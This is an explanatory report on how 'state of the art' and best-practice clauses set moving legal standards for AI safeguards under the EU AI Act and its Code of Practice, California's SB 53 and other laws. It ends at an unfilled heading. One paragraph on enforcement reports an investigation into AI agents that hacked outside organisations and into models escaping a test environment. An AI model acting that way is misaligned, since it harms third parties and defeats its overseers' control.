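# "State of the art" and industry best-practice clauses as moving standards for AI safeguards

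## What is a moving standard for AI safeguards?

A moving standard, which lawyers also call a dynamic reference, is a legal duty whose content depends on something that changes, such as current practice or technology. When practice improves, the duty becomes more demanding even if nobody amends the text. The usual signs are the phrases "state of the art" and "best practice". Laws on pollution, workplace safety and data security have used such wording for decades, and lawmakers now use it to determine which safeguards an AI developer must have. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from an AI model, such as a filter on its outputs, a limit on who may use it, or protection for its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

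The leading example comes from the European Union, whose 2024 AI Act puts extra duties on companies that make the most powerful models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. It lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories; xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act binds all these companies, whether or not they signed the Code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had power to enforce the extra duties with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models,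 block market access*.

### Which models, and which risks

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced systems. The term is relative, so a model drops out of the category as better ones appear.

The AI Act's corresponding term is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and the company that develops such a model and places it on the market is its provider. Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk that comes with the abilities of the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the businesses and products built on the model. It may harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Signatories of the Code must always examine four such risks: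 help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people.

Article 55 of the Act, reproduced with annotations in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, sets out the extra duties. A provider must evaluate its model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

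A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It typically defines levels of dangerous capability and commits the developer to certain safeguards once a model reaches each level. OpenAI and Anthropic had such policies before the Code existed, as Soder and Prović (2025) note in *From Code to Compliance*. Signatories to the Code must now have one that explains how they decide that a risk is acceptable. CSET points out that providers choose the acceptable level themselves but must do so in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the level just before a release.

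### One duty, worded three ways

A lawmaker who wants to prevent the theft of a model's weights could set a fixed standard, such as requiring every employee with access to the weights to log in with two factors, for instance a password and a code sent to a phone. The lawmaker could instead require a result, such as keeping the chance of theft below one in a thousand per year. A third option is a moving standard, which would require the developer to protect the weights with state-of-the-art security without specifying measures or a required result.

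Now suppose that attackers learn to trick employees into giving up the phone codes, and that careful companies switch to physical keys that plug into the computer. A developer that stays with phone codes still meets the fixed standard, since it has its two factors. It may have breached the required result, but to know that, somebody has to estimate the new chance of theft. Under the moving standard it must change over as soon as the keys count as state of the art. (When exactly that is turns out to be a hard question.)

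Fixed standards are more familiar than moving ones. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a speed limit, where a driver knows beforehand that 70 miles per hour is allowed and 71 is not, and a camera can check. A fixed standard can also require a result, as an emissions limit does. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), the law professor Cary Coglianese explains that such limits are attractive because each firm may find its own cheapest way to cut pollution. But he adds that they work only if officials can specify, measure and monitor the result, and Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. Results are even harder to measure for AI than for exhaust gas, because no instrument can measure the probability that a model will help someone start an epidemic.

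Schuett and colleagues contrast the speed limit with a duty to "drive at a reasonable speed", which they call a principle. Applying that principle requires a judgment about a particular driver on a particular road. A moving standard is closely related, but it requires a comparison with what others do. It is like a law telling everyone to drive as carefully as the best drivers now do, which can be applied only by finding out what those drivers are doing.

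A moving standard also differs from a required result, though both leave the firm to work out the details. In a slide presentation on the design of regulation, Coglianese separates commands about means, which tell a firm to take or avoid an action, from commands about ends. "Use state-of-the-art tests" is a command about means, even though it doesn't specify which tests to use. A developer that ran state-of-the-art tests would meet that particular duty even if it then released a dangerous model.

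The Code's chapter on safety and security (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) uses all three wordings. An appendix on security sets fixed requirements: multi-factor authentication, encryption of at least 256-bit strength, and a check at least every six months on who can access unreleased weights. The rule on whether to proceed with a model sets a required result, that the systemic risks be "acceptable". The moving standard applies to the methods signatories use to evaluate models, work out how harm might come about and estimate how likely it is, which must be "at least state-of-the-art".

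None of these is a pure example of its type. A signatory may depart from the listed security measures if it reaches the same objective by other means, so the fixed list is partly a list of results. The required result is stated as a word, without a number, and each provider defines that word in its own framework. Still, the distribution makes sense. The drafters could specify strong encryption because engineers have long agreed on what it is. Methods for testing a model for dangerous abilities are new, and anything the drafters specified in 2025 might have looked naive by 2027.

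### Why lawmakers leave the content open

Soder and Prović describe the dilemma behind the Code, which is that overly specific rules go out of date before they apply, while overly vague ones leave companies guessing. The AI Act's test for which models are powerful enough to carry extra duties illustrates the first problem. Under the Act, a model is presumed to qualify if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote in July 2025 that this threshold had covered a handful of models when the Act passed and might cover hundreds within a few years. They had been drafting the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. Soder and Prović put the number of models above the threshold at roughly 33 that same month.

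Lawmakers anticipated this problem. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text of 27 July 2026, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", but the figure in that text is still 10^25. Although the threshold was easy to check and had a built-in procedure for changing it, it no longer fit its purpose well after about a year and went unchanged for another. A detailed list of safeguards would contain many numbers that could become outdated in the same way.

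Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulation of frontier AI begin with broad principles. They explicitly assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Their recommendation also depends heavily on the assumption that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practice is adequate than at writing the detailed rule themselves. This is plausible, because an official who could not design a test for biological risk may well be able to tell a thorough one from a perfunctory one, particularly when comparing several companies' tests.

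But judging also takes people, and the chairs of the safety chapter complained that no one in the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had the job of following developments at the frontier. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff. A year later, days before the enforcement powers began, the unit that evaluates models had 36, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

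The remaining reason is that amending a text takes time. In Europe, standards bodies ordinarily work out the technical detail, which Soder and Prović say can take years. The Code was meant to be quicker, but it still took eleven months and involved more than a thousand participants. Its chairs proposed a review about every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. Between reviews, phrases like "state of the art" have to cover whatever has changed.

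The EU can change even primary rules on AI quickly when the political will is there. On 19 November 2025, the Commission published a proposal to amend the AI Act, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. But the EU can't plausibly amend the Act every time someone finds a better way to test a model.

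### What the open wording costs

The burden of a moving standard falls first on the firm, which cannot tell from the text alone what it must do. A compliance officer who wants to know which evaluations a new model needs will find that the Code gives examples of methods, requires scientific rigour and suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. But the Code contains no test that a firm could run to establish that it has complied. The officer has to find out what others are doing, some of it confidential, and judge whether it is good enough. Signatories must also be able to justify to the AI Office why they relied on a particular method as best practice or state of the art.

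Open-ended duties also create problems for regulators. According to Schuett and colleagues' comparison of rules and principles, such duties cost more to enforce, make compliance harder to verify, and leave room for arbitrary decisions. Fixed rules have drawbacks too, because firms tick boxes and look for loopholes, so these problems alone don't settle which approach is better.

Whether the law should leave the content of the standard open might depend on the position of the regulated firms. If the law measures developers by what leading developers do, the leading developers help set their own duty and could keep it light by doing little. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they don't recommend open principles alone. They want regulators and third parties to watch closely how developers apply the principles, and they want governments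 to build up expertise urgently. They also expect the regime to become more rule-based over time.

### Four questions to put to any such clause

Two laws can both use the words "state of the art" and require quite different things. A clause's requirements depend on who is in the group used for comparison, how far the duty exceeds ordinary practice, whether cost counts, and who decides that the benchmark has moved.

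In a hypothetical case, six developers must check whether their models could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Four of them give the model a written exam. The fifth gives the exam and also pays biologists to spend a month trying to get dangerous help from the model. The sixth does nothing. A university group has published a better test, but no developer uses it.

The reference group is what the law measures a firm against, which could be other firms, products on sale or published research. If the group includes only the six developers, the university's test has no legal weight until one of them adopts it. If it includes research, all six may already fall short of the standard. The group's size also matters, because one firm's change in practice can shift the standard when the group is small. In a set of questions and answers, the European Commission describes models with systemic risk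 as the work of a handful of companies.

A firm that knows which group it is compared with still needs to know what level it must meet. If it must do what is customary among the six firms, it has to set the written exam, but if it must match the best of them, it also has to hire the biologists. Some clauses require more than any firm now does. The EU Code, for example, defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice.

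A safeguard that takes a month of specialists' time is a small expense for Google but may be a serious one for a start-up. Some clauses let a firm cite cost as a reason not to adopt a safeguard, some forbid this, and many don't address it. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), The Future Society's summary of a policy memo on the Code, proposes a middle position. A measure should strike the best balance of effectiveness and burden, but uncertain or elevated risks can justify a more demanding one even at greater cost. The Code's recitals already say that effort should be proportionate to the risk, but that test doesn't take cost into account. Under it alone, a firm facing a grave risk would get no relief even if the safeguard were ruinously expensive.

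Finally, somebody has to determine whether the benchmark has moved. If the university's test really is better, the developers' duty might change when the result is published, when a second laboratory confirms it, when a regulator announces it, or only when a court reviews the matter after an accident. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., 2026) finds that neither the AI Act nor the Code specifies how to tell which measures qualify as state of the art, how to settle rival claims, or when to revise what regulators expect. Until someone settles these questions, a developer may fall below the standard without notice, or all six could equally continue unchanged for years.

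## What does the EU Code of Practice mean by "state of the art"?

The Code defines "state of the art" but doesn't specify how to tell which measures qualify. Three entries in the glossary of its safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, make sense only when read together.

"Best practice" means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as best for assessing and reducing such risks "at any given point in time". "State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether a provider achieves this through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

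Best practice and the state of the art are therefore two levels, one above the other. A measure at either level, or above both, is appropriate if it is fit for its purpose.

The two levels also differ in whose views or work count. Best practice depends on the opinion of a small group of companies. If they agree that a written exam is the best test of dangerous biological knowledge, it is best practice even if biologists elsewhere disagree. The definition doesn't state how many providers must agree, or whether they must also use the method. The state of the art includes research, so the university's virus test from the earlier example could qualify even if no developer uses it. People could still argue about whether a single new paper is the forefront or just a promising idea.

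The Code's definition of "appropriate" lists three ways a measure can qualify, none of them below best practice. On a strict reading, a measure that falls short of best practice can't be appropriate, however well it seems to work. On a looser reading, the three are only illustrations, and a measure needs only to be fit for purpose. The Code's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims, don't settle which reading is right, because they allow for methods "less advanced" than the state of the art, which could mean best practice or something below it.

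### What happens when everyone complies

Suppose the six developers in the earlier example all hire biologists to probe their models and come to agree that this is the best way to test them, making it best practice. Because the state of the art goes beyond best practice, hiring biologists no longer counts as state of the art, and a developer required to use state-of-the-art tests must find a better one. The university's test would qualify, but once all six adopt it and agree on its merits, it also becomes best practice and they need another.

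Taken literally, this duty can become impossible to meet. If the six developers already use the best known test, nothing lies beyond best practice, so they all fail the duty because they all did what it required. If one developer refused to accept the new test, the other five might meet the duty, because the test would not yet be accepted practice.

There are good legal grounds for avoiding this result. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on who inside a company answers for risk under the Code, applies the usual methods of EU law. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, the purpose, proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should be read so that it has a practical effect. A duty that nobody can perform is disproportionate, and a duty that becomes impossible once everyone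 performs it has little practical effect. The Code's recital on interpretation also requires signatories to read every commitment in light of the objective of assessing and reducing systemic risks.

So the more sensible reading is that "goes beyond best practice" describes where the forefront normally lies. When practice catches up with research, a developer at the forefront still complies. Universal adoption doesn't raise the standard by itself, but the duty rises again once somebody finds a better method.

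The six companies also cannot easily lower the standard by agreement. If they all dismiss the biologists as too expensive and declare the written exam best, best practice falls, but the university's published test is still at the forefront of research. This protection is weaker for governance, where companies' own practices make up much of the forefront.

The chapter requires signatories to assess their safety framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and to update it so that it stays at least state-of-the-art. They must also give the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why a model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires them to update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. One listed example is a development that materially improves the state of the art of evaluation methods. Publication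 of the university's test could therefore oblige a signatory to update its report on a model already on the market "within a reasonable amount of time". The list does not include the publication of a better filter.

### Where the words bind

The chapter contains ten commitments, divided into measures, and the level of duty varies among them.

| What the signatory must do | Level required | Provision |
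|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework and keep it current | State of the art | Measures 1.1 and 1.3 |
| Evaluate the model | At least state of the art | Measure 3.2 |
| Bring out the model's full abilities during evaluation (elicitation) | At least state of the art | Appendix 3.2 |
| Work out how harm might come about (risk modelling) | At least state of the art | Measure 3.3 |
| Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is | At least state of the art | Measure 3.4 |
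| Test whether safety mitigations work | At least state of the art | Appendix 3.3 |
| Monitor the model after release | Appropriate | Measure 3.5 |
| Put safety mitigations in place, such as filters | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust against attack | Measure 5.1 |
| Protect the weights | Appropriate to a security goal that the signatory defines, using listed measures or equivalents | Measures 6.1 and 6.2 |

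Apart from the framework row, every row with the term "state of the art" covers assessing how dangerous a model is, while in the rows on making it less dangerous the term is "appropriate". A signatory must therefore measure its risks with the best available methods, but it has more freedom in deciding what to do about them.

In the measuring rows, the Code sometimes adds other requirements to "state of the art". Evaluations must also be scientifically rigorous, which the Code explains as accurate within the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Elicitation must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. So if real attackers can get more out of a model than a signatory's testers did, the signatory can't defend itself by showing that other companies' testers did no better. This standard changes with attackers' skill, even if industry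 practice stays the same.

Risk estimation has no such minimum. Measure 3.4 requires state-of-the-art methods but allows the result to be expressed as a score, and one of its examples is the single word "moderate". This may fairly reflect the field, but it shows that "state of the art" requires little where the forefront is not very advanced.

The Code treats measuring risk and reducing it differently, which some summaries miss. Measure 5.1, on safety mitigations, doesn't contain the phrase "state of the art," though Soder and Prović describe the Code as requiring "state of the art" measures for safety mitigation. The measure requires mitigations that hold up sufficiently under attack, taking into account how the signatory releases the model. Its examples include cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting early access to vetted users.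 Under Commitment 5, which includes this measure, the mitigations must make the systemic risks acceptable.

The AI Act is one likely reason for the difference. Article 55 applies "state of the art" to evaluation protocols and tools, but not to the duty to mitigate systemic risks. The chairs who drafted the chapter mention "challenging legal constraints", and a voluntary tool for complying with Article 55 could hardly go far beyond the article's requirements without deterring signatories.

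The drafting process may also have contributed. The Code went through four published versions. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows that one working group handled risk assessment and another technical risk mitigation, so different people were responsible for the two halves of the table. According to its introduction, the third draft refined the second draft's commitments and measures but kept the Code's objectives unchanged.

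At least one duty became weaker between the drafts and the final text. Soder and Prović report that earlier versions contained provisions on whistleblowers and that the final one only refers to the existing EU directive. That is slightly too harsh, because the final chapter still lists not retaliating against whistleblowers, though only as an example of a healthy risk culture.

### The first recital

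According to the chapter's first recital, a signatory will "often" have to match or exceed the state of the art for its measures to be appropriate. The exception is where a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk.

By default, an appropriate filter is a state-of-the-art filter. A signatory can use a simpler one only if it shows that doing so leaves no systemic risk. Read literally, this exception is very narrow, because hardly any safeguard rules out a risk conclusively. It might apply to a model that knows almost no biology, for which a crude filter against biological misuse is enough and may not be necessary at all.

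The recital's exception is also stricter than the rest of the chapter. Measure 4.1 requires that risks be acceptable, with a safety margin, under criteria that each signatory writes for itself. A risk can be acceptable without having been conclusively ruled out, so a signatory could meet its own criteria with a mediocre filter and still fall outside the exception.

Any finding of breach would have to rest mainly on Measure 5.1, because recitals in EU law guide the reading of operative provisions but don't normally create duties of their own. This recital also says "often", so its default allows for other exceptions. It still gives the AI Office a strong argument that a signatory with a second-rate safeguard owes the Office an explanation.

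### Provisions that hold the benchmark in place

Three provisions work against the upward movement. They concern models that resemble an older model or that are weaker than an openly available one.

The Code allows a signatory to treat certain models as "safe reference models" for a particular systemic risk. A model can qualify if it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its report, or if it was on the market before the chapter appeared on 10 July 2025. In both cases the signatory must have enough insight into how the model works and no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. A model released in early 2025 can therefore serve as a reference for later ones even if nobody assessed it by the Code's methods.

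The insight requirement limits whose models a signatory can use. The Code assumes that a signatory has sufficient insight into its own models and into any model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A competitor's closed model will rarely qualify. The provision therefore differs from the marginal-risk clauses in some developers' policies, which let a developer relax safeguards because of what competitors have released.

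A new model is "similarly safe or safer" than its reference model if it meets three conditions. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher on short, state-of-the-art benchmarks of general ability and the dangerous ability in question. The two models must also have no known differences, including in safety mitigations, that would materially increase the risk.

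Such a model gets lighter scrutiny. The signatory needn't bring in independent evaluators for that risk or give them free access after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory also needn't send the AI Office an updated Model Report every six months. It must still submit the original report, which has to justify treating the model as similarly safe or safer. Nothing in the text exempts the signatory from doing its own state-of-the-art evaluation. The exemption can't cover a large increase in ability, but it could allow small increases to add up across models. Signatories may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and a model that has passed the full assessment can become the reference for the next. The only limit on a long chain of such steps is the requirement that nobody have reasonable grounds to think the risks unacceptable.

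The exemption for security covers more capable models as the industry advances. Under the Code, a model needs no protection against theft if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. Each stronger open release therefore lets signatories leave more capable models unprotected, even if the company that published it hasn't signed the Code. Unlike the test for similarly safe models, the exemption doesn't separate general ability from dangerous ability, so it is unclear how it applies to a model that is worse than an open one at most things but better at designing viruses.

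### Cheaper methods and written reasons

Under the Code, the state of the art can advance without placing a heavier burden on providers. According to the recital on innovation, a provider advances it if they can demonstrate equal or superior safety through more efficient means, and others should consider adopting that method. The same applies to more precise safeguards, such as one that reduces biological risk without blocking useful medical research.

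This makes cost relevant indirectly. The recital doesn't allow a developer to use a worse safeguard because a better one is too expensive, but if the developer finds a way to get the same protection at a tenth of the cost, its method counts as an advance. Small and medium-sized companies may put less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation, but the chapter doesn't set a lower standard for the evaluations themselves.

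The duty to justify such choices to the AI Office is of some importance because so much depends on which level a method has reached. Measure 10.1 requires the justification only on request, and the signatory needn't keep its reasons in one document. In practice, someone at the company has to classify each important method, knowing that an official may ask why the company didn't use something better.

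### The legal force of the Code

Article 55 of the Act imposes the binding duty and allows a provider to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard. Article 56 provides for such codes and requires their measures to be proportionate to the risks. The European Commission says that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that this Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance.

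The Code gives signatories an accepted way to show compliance, but they must still show it, which includes defending their view of the state of the art. Article 55 attaches the "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company complies with the law, to harmonised standards rather than to the Code. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) overstates the Code's benefit when it states that companies following the Code gain this presumption.

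The fines under Article 101 are for infringing the Act, although AI Frontiers describes them as penalties for violating the Code. The distinction matters most for safeguards. A signatory that runs outdated evaluations breaks a commitment under the Code and probably breaches Article 55 too, because both require evaluations to reflect the state of the art. A signatory with an outdated filter loses a convenient way to prove compliance, but the Commission would still have to establish that the company failed to mitigate systemic risk.

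Signing the Code has other advantages, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), the law firm Bristows' account of the Commission's guidelines. The Commission focuses on whether signatories adhere to the Code and may treat signing as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. In the first year, it also treated signatories that hadn't yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith.

A company that doesn't sign the Code must report to the AI Office how it complies, and the guidelines refer to a gap analysis that compares its measures with those in the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code is therefore still partly a benchmark for Meta, which declined to sign. Meta may meet Article 55 in a different way, but it will probably have to explain how its measures differ from the Code's.

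Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that day. Bristows gives the deadline for older models as 2 August 2027. This creates a further gap, because a model from early 2025 can already act as a safe reference for newer ones two years before it has to comply itself.

### Enforcement since August 2026

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the enforcement powers the Commission has had since 2 August. The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101.

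AI Frontiers doubted in 2025 that the fines would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. It is harder for a company to treat having its model taken off the market as a business expense. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models.

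So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know about protection against model theft, outside evaluators' access, the handling of outside safety recommendations, and monitoring after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request and then a fine.

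A harder case followed in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, the AI Office sent the two companies requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If it doesn't, the AI Office won't have to decide whether the companies' safeguards were state of the art.

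*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the questioning in late November. The enforcement steps reported up to early December 2026 are requests for information, with no reported fine and no ruling on what the state of the art requires.

Cases may also take a long time. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. Such a delay matters more for a moving standard than for a fixed one, because the Commission and the company might have to argue in 2034 about what was at the forefront of filter design in 2026. The Code requires signatories to keep descriptions of their evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after release. The list that includes their justifications comes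 after the sentence that sets this period, so it isn't clear that the period applies to the justifications too.

### A weaker filter

Imagine a signatory called Alder sells public access to a model with expert knowledge of viruses. Its filter is meant to block requests for help with weapons, but skilled attackers get past it in 30 of 100 attempts. Alder's rival Birch has published a filter that the same attackers get past in 3 of 100. No other provider uses Birch's filter yet.

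Measure 5.1 requires Alder's safeguards as a whole to be appropriate and sufficiently robust, so Alder doesn't have to copy Birch. It may point to other layers, such as training the model to refuse and closing the accounts of people who keep trying. How it releases the model also matters. If only 20 vetted laboratories had access, 30 successes in 100 might be tolerable, but with public access it is hard to see how they could be unless the other layers stop nearly everything that the filter lets through.

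The first recital makes Alder's position worse. Birch's filter is a good candidate for the state of the art, since it is at the forefront of technology and ahead of what providers generally accept. Alder's weaker filter then needs the exception, but Alder can't claim to have conclusively ruled out a risk when almost a third of the attacks succeed. Alder also can't rely on the efficiency recital just because its filter is cheaper, since that recital requires equal or superior results.

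Alder has much less freedom in how it tests the filter. Appendix 3.3 requires state-of-the-art techniques for checking whether safety mitigations work, including under attack. If the best published attacks succeed 30 times in 100, Alder can't rely on an older set that succeeds only 5 times. Its Model Report must describe the filter, how it meets Measure 5.1, and its limitations. If the AI Office asks, Alder must justify the choice.

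The exemptions hardly help Alder. It can't use Birch's model as a reference because that model is closed. It could use its own model from early 2025 if the new one is no more capable and at least as well protected, but that would only excuse it from using outside evaluators, and Measure 5.1 would still apply. If a stronger model were free to download, Alder could stop guarding its weights against theft, but it would have to keep its filter, because that exemption applies only to security.

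Under Measure 4.2, Alder may continue only if it determines that the remaining risk is acceptable under the criteria in its own framework. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must strengthen its safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model, and then assess the risk again.

Now suppose that a year later the other providers have adopted Birch's filter and agree that it is the best. It has become best practice, and Alder's filter falls below even that standard. On the strict reading of "appropriate", Alder now breaches Measure 5.1 without having changed anything. On the looser reading, Alder may still argue that its safeguards are good enough. To fine Alder, the Commission would have to show that Alder failed to mitigate systemic risk under Article 55. Birch's filter would be strong evidence of what Alder could have done, but Article 55 wouldn't make that filter the legal minimum.

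## What do similar clauses in other AI laws require?

Under the EU Code, Alder must test its filter with methods at the forefront of research. Few other AI laws require that much. Most of those that mention best practice or the state of the art only require a firm to take the benchmark into account or describe how it uses it, or let the firm rely on it as a defence. What a firm must do with a benchmark can matter more than the benchmark itself, because matching a mediocre one may take more work than describing an approach to an excellent one.

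### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act also uses "state of the art", with a different meaning, in its rules for "high-risk" systems. These include software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. The requirements for these systems include risk management, human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Under Article 8, systems must meet the requirements taking into account their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies".

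The words "generally acknowledged" set Article 8's benchmark behind the forefront of the field. Suppose a university publishes a better way to test whether a hiring tool marks down older applicants. Under the Code's definition, the method could be state of the art at once. Under Article 8, it counts only when specialists generally accept it, which might take years. Even then, the tool's maker only has to take it into account. The maker could keep its older test if it can show that the tool still meets the Act's requirements, though it could hardly claim to be unaware of the new one. Article 8 therefore helps define words like "appropriate" without requiring anyone to match a particular method.

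Article 8 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention cost. Article 50, on marking AI-generated content, lists "the costs of implementation" alongside the generally acknowledged state of the art. A company that argues under Article 8 that a safeguard is too expensive will have to explain why the legislature mentioned cost only in Article 50.

Most firms will probably never argue about what specialists acknowledge as the state of the art. European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards for high-risk systems, and a firm that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. In practice, this gives the firm a fixed standard, because it keeps the presumption even if the field advances, until the standards bodies revise the text or the Commission withdraws its recognition.

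The EU postponed the rules partly because the standards were late. Most high-risk requirements were due to start in August 2026. The amending regulation of July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. National market surveillance authorities will enforce the requirements, and the maximum fine is the same as for providers of general-purpose models.

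South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, makes one duty depend on what is technically possible rather than on what other companies do. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, for instance in health care or hiring, must have a plan for explaining its results as far as this is technically feasible. If researchers find a way to explain results that nobody can explain today, the duty expands, even if no competitor uses the new method. The science ministry supervises compliance.

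### California's duty to describe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these larger developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, the first of which is incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

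This duty is light. The Act sets no level the developer must reach. It also doesn't define industry consensus, though the word "consensus" suggests that one developer's superior method doesn't count until the others agree. A framework could state that a committee reads new standards every spring and adopts those it finds suitable. If the committee meets every spring and adopts nothing, the developer has probably complied. California's Attorney General might argue that a framework that incorporates no standards can't describe how the developer incorporates them, but that is a weak basis for a penalty.

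The version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that the bill once required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", and that one draft required outside audits from 2030. Both requirements were dropped, and later amendments added the item on best practices. Under another clause in the final text, developers reporting on a new model are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices.

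The Act did turn one industry practice into law. According to its findings, the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and the Act made them compulsory for every large developer. But it did this only once, so if the leading developers all start paying biologists to probe their models, SB 53 does not oblige the others to follow.

California chose this design deliberately. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management while government bodies verify what they claim. The aim is to collect evidence for later laws. That is reasonable when nobody knows which safeguards work, but it means that SB 53 sets hardly any minimum requirements for safeguards.

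### Keeping a promise and matching the best

SB 53 requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, which makes the framework enforceable. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Liability under this clause depends on whether the developer did what it promised, regardless of how good its safeguards were.

Suppose Alder and Birch are both large developers under SB 53. In its framework, Alder promises that its filter will let through fewer than 40 of every 100 attacks. It lets through 30, so Alder complies. Birch promises fewer than 5, and its filter normally lets through 3, but after a faulty update it lets through 8. Birch has broken its framework and may owe a penalty, while Alder owes nothing, even though its filter lets through almost four times as many attacks. If the law instead required developers to match the best safeguards, Alder could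 owe a penalty and Birch would not.

Birch can avoid the problem in future by promising less in its framework. SB 53 requires it to review the framework every year and to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change. The Act doesn't forbid weakening the framework. The main restraint is the risk of embarrassment, since customers, journalists and legislators can compare the two versions.

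A developer can also bind itself to a moving standard. If Birch's framework promises that its tests will match the best published methods, that promise becomes enforceable, and what it requires changes as researchers publish better methods. A developer that falsely claims in public to be keeping such a promise may also breach the Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements, unless it made the claim reasonably and in good faith. The legally safest framework makes modest, precise promises, but whether developers write one depends on how much they gain from looking careful.

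The Act's procedure for keeping up with technology concerns who the law covers. California's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer. The legislature would still have to act on the advice. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticizes the law because it "lacks updateability". The paper proposes that federal agencies set formal standards, which could draw on best practices that emerge from companies' own commitments. Under this proposal, an agency would decide which practices become binding.

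### How New York changed its mind

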